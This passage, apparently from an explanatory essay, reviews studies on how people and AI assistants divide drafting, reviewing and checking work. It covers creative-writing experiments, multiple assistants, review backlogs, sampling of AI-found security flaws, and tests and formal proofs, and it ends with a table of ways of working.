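An office can make drafts less alike by varying what they share, such as the plan behind them. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested whether a person contributes most by planning, writing, reviewing or revising a short story. Each story had a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. People did every stage of some stories, and GPT-4 Turbo did every stage of others. For the rest, people took one role and the AI did everything else.

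Another 227 people rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 7 without knowing how the stories had been made. Stories by AI alone averaged 5.10 for creativity, compared with 4.35 for stories by people alone. The AI stories were less varied, averaging 0.19 compared with 0.53 on a measure of how much the embeddings of stories on the same prompt differed.

| Role taken by people | Human contributions per story | Variety of the final stories |
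|---|---|---|
| Reviewing | 2 | 0.21 |
| Writing the draft | 1 | 0.28 |
| Planning | 1 | 0.36 |
| Revising | 2 | 0.40 |

Planning produced almost as much variety as revising, with one human contribution instead of two, and the difference in variety could be due to chance. First drafts were about equally varied whether a person had written the plan or the draft. But the AI's later revisions removed about twice as much variety from the human-written drafts. Li and colleagues suggest that the AI's plan had already anchored those writers. When AI wrote stories alone, its revisions mostly reworded the text or added detail, while people working without AI more often cut or changed parts of the plot.

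People who only reviewed added no clear variety, because the AI often ignored their suggestions. They also enjoyed the work less than people who wrote drafts. Offices that let AI plan and write everything and then ask a person for comments may have the same problems. However, these reviewers were suggesting ways to make a story more creative. Someone who checks a report for wrong figures may contribute much more, if somebody acts on the corrections.

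Li and colleagues recommend planning as the best compromise, because it added variety while keeping creativity at the AI's level. The evidence that creativity stayed at that level is weak. Final stories averaged 5.33 for creativity when people reviewed and 4.54 when they revised, but there were only 22 to 24 complete sets of drafts and revisions per role, so even this difference could be due to chance. A moderate loss of creativity from human planning could therefore have gone unnoticed. The model is also old, and a newer one might follow reviewers' suggestions more closely.

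### AI as writer or critic

The order of drafting matters for a single writer too. In the phone-case experiment, Chen and Chan (2024, *Large language model in creative work*) measured the ads' success by clicks on social media. Marketing experts who started from GPT-4's draft became anchored on it and wrote worse ads. Ghostwriting by GPT-4 brought no significant benefit overall, but its comments made non-experts' ads more like the experts' in meaning.

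Writing a draft before seeing the AI's protects an expert from anchoring, but it takes longer, and the effort is wasted if the AI's draft would have been better. In Merali's experiment, people who used the strongest models submitted worse work than those models produced alone. The right order therefore depends on whether the person or the assistant writes the better first draft, which may change with each new model.

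An employer can compare two ways of using an assistant with a small trial. Each analyst writes some reports and then asks the assistant for criticism, and produces the others by editing the assistant's draft. A coin flip decides which method to use for each report, and someone who doesn't know which was used grades the results. The employer should also record the time spent, since a slightly better report may not be worth three more hours.

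### One assistant or several

A second assistant might catch what the first one misses or suggest different ideas. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had 247 people write two short essays each, with no AI, one assistant or two. People with one assistant had either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, and people with two had both, each with its own role. On an argumentative essay, for example, one raised counterarguments while the other commented on logic and evidence. The assistants gave brief feedback instead of writing the essays.

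| | No AI | One assistant | Two assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, on a scale of 1 to 5 | – | +0.33 | +0.23 |
| Similarity of ideas between writers | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.737 |

Using either one AI assistant or two improved the essays, and the difference in quality between the two arrangements could be due to chance. People with one assistant had more similar ideas than people without AI, while people with two did not. But the direct comparison between one assistant and two was inconclusive (*p* = 0.065), so the paper's claim that using two preserved more variety is plausible but not established.

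The experiment also changed the number of assistants, the mixture of models and the roles at once. If the roles made the difference, an office could get the same benefit by asking one assistant for two kinds of criticism. People with two assistants were also the most likely to feel overwhelmed or confused, and they found the help less useful than people with one did.

Kumar and colleagues also tested combinations of assistants for teaching math. After practicing with a tutor, people solved 59% of similar problems without help, compared with 42% for those who had practiced alone. Adding two simulated classmates who made typical mistakes raised this to 65%, but the improvement over the tutor alone could be due to chance. In both experiments, the first assistant clearly helped, but there was little evidence that adding more helped further.

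### Having an assistant and using it well

*Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks* (Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in Venice in which 360 people had about 15 minutes to describe what they would create if they could create things by thought. A randomly chosen group had access to ChatGPT. Four outside readers scored each text from 1 to 10. Compared with people who had no access, those who used ChatGPT scored 0.41 points higher, and those who had access but didn't use it scored no higher.

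People chose whether to use ChatGPT, so the users might have written better texts anyway. We can check this because access was assigned at random. Access raised scores by 0.30 points on average, and 77% of the people who had it used it. If access did nothing for the others, the users gained an average of 0.30/0.77, or 0.39 points, which is close to the direct comparison.

Scores were highest among people who sent about eight messages. There is no similar check on this result, and since people with access sent only about three messages on average, the peak depends on a minority who sent many more. Atzori and colleagues interpret the peak as a sign that people were exploring and refining ideas instead of copying, but texts that shared more wording with ChatGPT's replies also scored higher, so copying may have helped some people. The result is not a good reason for an office to set a target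 of eight messages, and someone who sends fifteen may be stuck.

In *How and for Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 250 employees of a technology consulting firm to work with or without ChatGPT for a week. Supervisors and outside reviewers judged the employees' creativity. According to Tulane University, where Sun teaches, employees with ChatGPT had more novel and practical ideas on average. Those who planned their approach, reflected on it and adjusted it as they worked gained the most.

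Skill at using AI also mattered in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), in which 179 students spent three days learning how language models work. Students with ChatGPT did better on average than those with other resources. The gains were largest for students who were good at getting useful answers from AI and checking them, and some of the least skilled may have done worse with it. But the students rated their own skill, and people who are good at using language models may also find it easier to learn about them.

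These studies don't show that teaching people to use AI more actively would give them the same gains, because nobody was randomly assigned to be reflective or skilled. But Anand and Idan randomly gave some beginners a map of which topics to study and in what order, which narrowed the gap between the best and worst results. A firm could try something similar with a one-page guide that lists what to decide before asking the assistant and what to check afterward.

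### Limits on unfinished work

A firm can't deliver checked reports faster than it can check them, however well its staff use AI. Suppose one person drafts 30 reports a week with AI, and a colleague who spends two hours checking each one gets through 20. The backlog grows by ten reports a week, so after ten weeks 100 are waiting, and a new one will wait five weeks for its turn. Clients still get only 20 reports a week, and some of those answer questions that no longer matter.

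A *work-in-progress limit* prevents this by capping the number of unfinished items. If the firm allows no more than ten reports to wait, a new one waits at most half a week. When ten are waiting, the drafter has to stop drafting and help check them. Each report takes an hour to draft and two to check, so two people working 40 hours each can finish almost 27 checked reports a week, a third more than before, even though the drafter writes fewer.

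A limit may also protect the quality of people's choices. In *Harnessing Abundance*, Kalman and Wan (2026) argue that when AI produces more than a team can evaluate, people fall back on shortcuts, such as accepting the first plausible draft or reusing the same prompt. Having more options can then make the team's work less varied. Their argument draws on research about information overload, but they did not test it in their own experiment.

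In searches for security flaws, AI's output can exceed people's capacity to deal with it. In May 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reported Anthropic's warning that verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws its model had found was the new bottleneck. By November 2, the company had disclosed 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 (12%) that had been patched (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the others had probably been disclosed too recently to have been fixed, but finding a flaw doesn't make users safer until someone installs a patch.

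### Checking a sample

When there is too much to check, a sample can show how much of it is good. Anthropic's model rated 6,202 of the possible flaws as high or critical in severity. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were in fact high or critical. Anthropic projected from these results that the full set contained nearly 3,900 flaws of that severity.

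If the sample was random, the margin of error is only about two percentage points. But the projection could be further off if the reviewers started with the clearest cases or the most important software. How the sample was chosen matters more than its size. A random sample of 100 would have estimated the share of severe flaws to within about ten points, with a small fraction of the reviewing work.

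A sample shows how many items are bad but not which ones. That is enough for an office deciding whether to trust an assistant with meeting summaries, but a maintainer must know that a particular flaw is real before changing the code. Small samples also give imprecise estimates of how often rare mistakes occur. If two of 20 sampled memos contain an error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%.

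An office can also give the AI work that is easy to check. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's researchers looked first for *memory corruption*, where a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, because monitoring software can confirm such flaws objectively. Claude removed duplicates and ranked its findings before any person saw them. With this approach, people may neglect important problems that are hard to confirm.

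### Tests and proofs

Automatic tests can check every item instead of a sample. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that works out rules a program should obey and tries many inputs to break them. One such rule might be that sorting a list never changes its length. The agent found bugs in widely used packages such as NumPy and Pandas, but the researchers still had to validate its findings by hand, since a broken rule may mean the agent chose the wrong rule.

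Tests are weakest when a program does the wrong thing without visibly failing. For example, a shop's website that lets customers use the same discount twice won't crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such *logic bugs* rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest methods worked best.

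A *formal proof* covers every possible input within stated limits, not just the inputs somebody tested. Writing one used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described how Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines. Reading them full time at 1,000 lines an hour would take about 90 years.

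Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that a small, verified program checks each proof and rejects any that is invalid, so it doesn't matter how many mistakes the AI makes before it succeeds. In the formula for choosing drafts, this program is an almost perfect chooser that takes almost no effort to run. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of being valid, 100 attempts will almost certainly produce a valid proof. If a person had to spend an hour checking each attempt, finding a valid one would take 20 hours on average.

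The same method works in mathematics. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long, and people took months to check it.

### What a proof leaves unchecked

A proof guarantees only the properties that someone stated. The library proofs cover 239 entry points that programmers use for testing, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a model of one kind of processor and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Within those limits, the programs will finish without a crash or memory error. But a photo viewer could meet this guarantee and still show every picture in the wrong colors.

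People therefore have to spend their time deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to writing the *specification*, the exact statement of what the software should do. In one case they discuss, Claude translated one of Anthropic's own programs into a formal language and, after a couple of short prompts, proposed 16 sets of bug fixes. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that it doesn't prove the program correct. Their company sells verification services, so it benefits if specifications remain difficult, but their point follows from the fact that a proof only shows that a program meets its specification.

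A specification saves the most time when it covers many tasks. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, the tasks were translations from one proof language to another, and one definition of a faithful translation was enough to check all of them. Theorem reports that this was 350 times as fast as verifying the translations manually. An analyst's clients all ask different questions, so no single definition of a good report would work for every client.

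Software can still check parts of a report, such as whether the totals add up, whether quotations match their sources and whether each figure appears in the filing it cites. If this replaced one of the analyst's two hours of checking, each report would take two hours instead of three, and the analyst could finish 15 checked reports in a 30-hour week instead of ten. The analyst would use the other hour of checking to judge whether the evidence supports the recommendation.

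AI's progress is harder to establish on judgments like that. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This shows a gap, but one round of papers can't show that it is growing. The gap could also widen while AI improves at both kinds of work. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models, which would provide better evidence.

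Automatic checks are one likely reason for a gap, because developers can use them to reward good answers during training and users can use them to discard bad ones afterward. For a business strategy or a research paper, both steps depend on slow and fallible human judgment.

### Choosing a way of working

Whether it is better to produce many drafts or careful ones depends on how much harm an error would do, how easily someone can check the result, and whether people need variety. Checking is easy only if it takes little effort and is reliable, so a quick read that misses half of the errors doesn't qualify.

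| Cost of an error | Checking | Need for variety | Example | Way of working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Easy | Low | A script that renames files | Let AI write it, run it on copies and fix what fails |
| Low | Easy | High | Online ads | Make many from different plans, test them and keep the best |
| Low | Hard | Low | Meeting summaries | Use one AI draft and check a random sample |
| Low | Hard | High | Themes for a staff event | Have people list ideas before AI adds more, then discuss a short list |
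| High | Easy | Low | Software with a precise specification | Let AI make many attempts, check all of them automatically and have experts review the specification |
| High | Easy | High | Designs for a machine part that software can test reliably | Start from several people's plans, test every design and have an engineer examine the best |
| High | Hard | Low | A safety manual | Write one careful draft, use AI as a critic and limit the number waiting for review |
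| High | Hard | High | A company's long-term strategy | Have several people plan separately before using AI, then develop a few plans carefully |

A single piece of work can belong in more than one row. Errors in the figures of an analyst's report can do serious harm, but the figures are easy to check because software can compare all of them with the filings. A wrong recommendation can also do serious harm and is hard to check, and a client choosing between strategies may want several opinions. The analyst could ask two colleagues to each write half a page of conclusions from the same evidence before seeing the assistant's draft. If all three agree, one careful report is probably enough, but otherwise the analyst should explain to the client why they differ.
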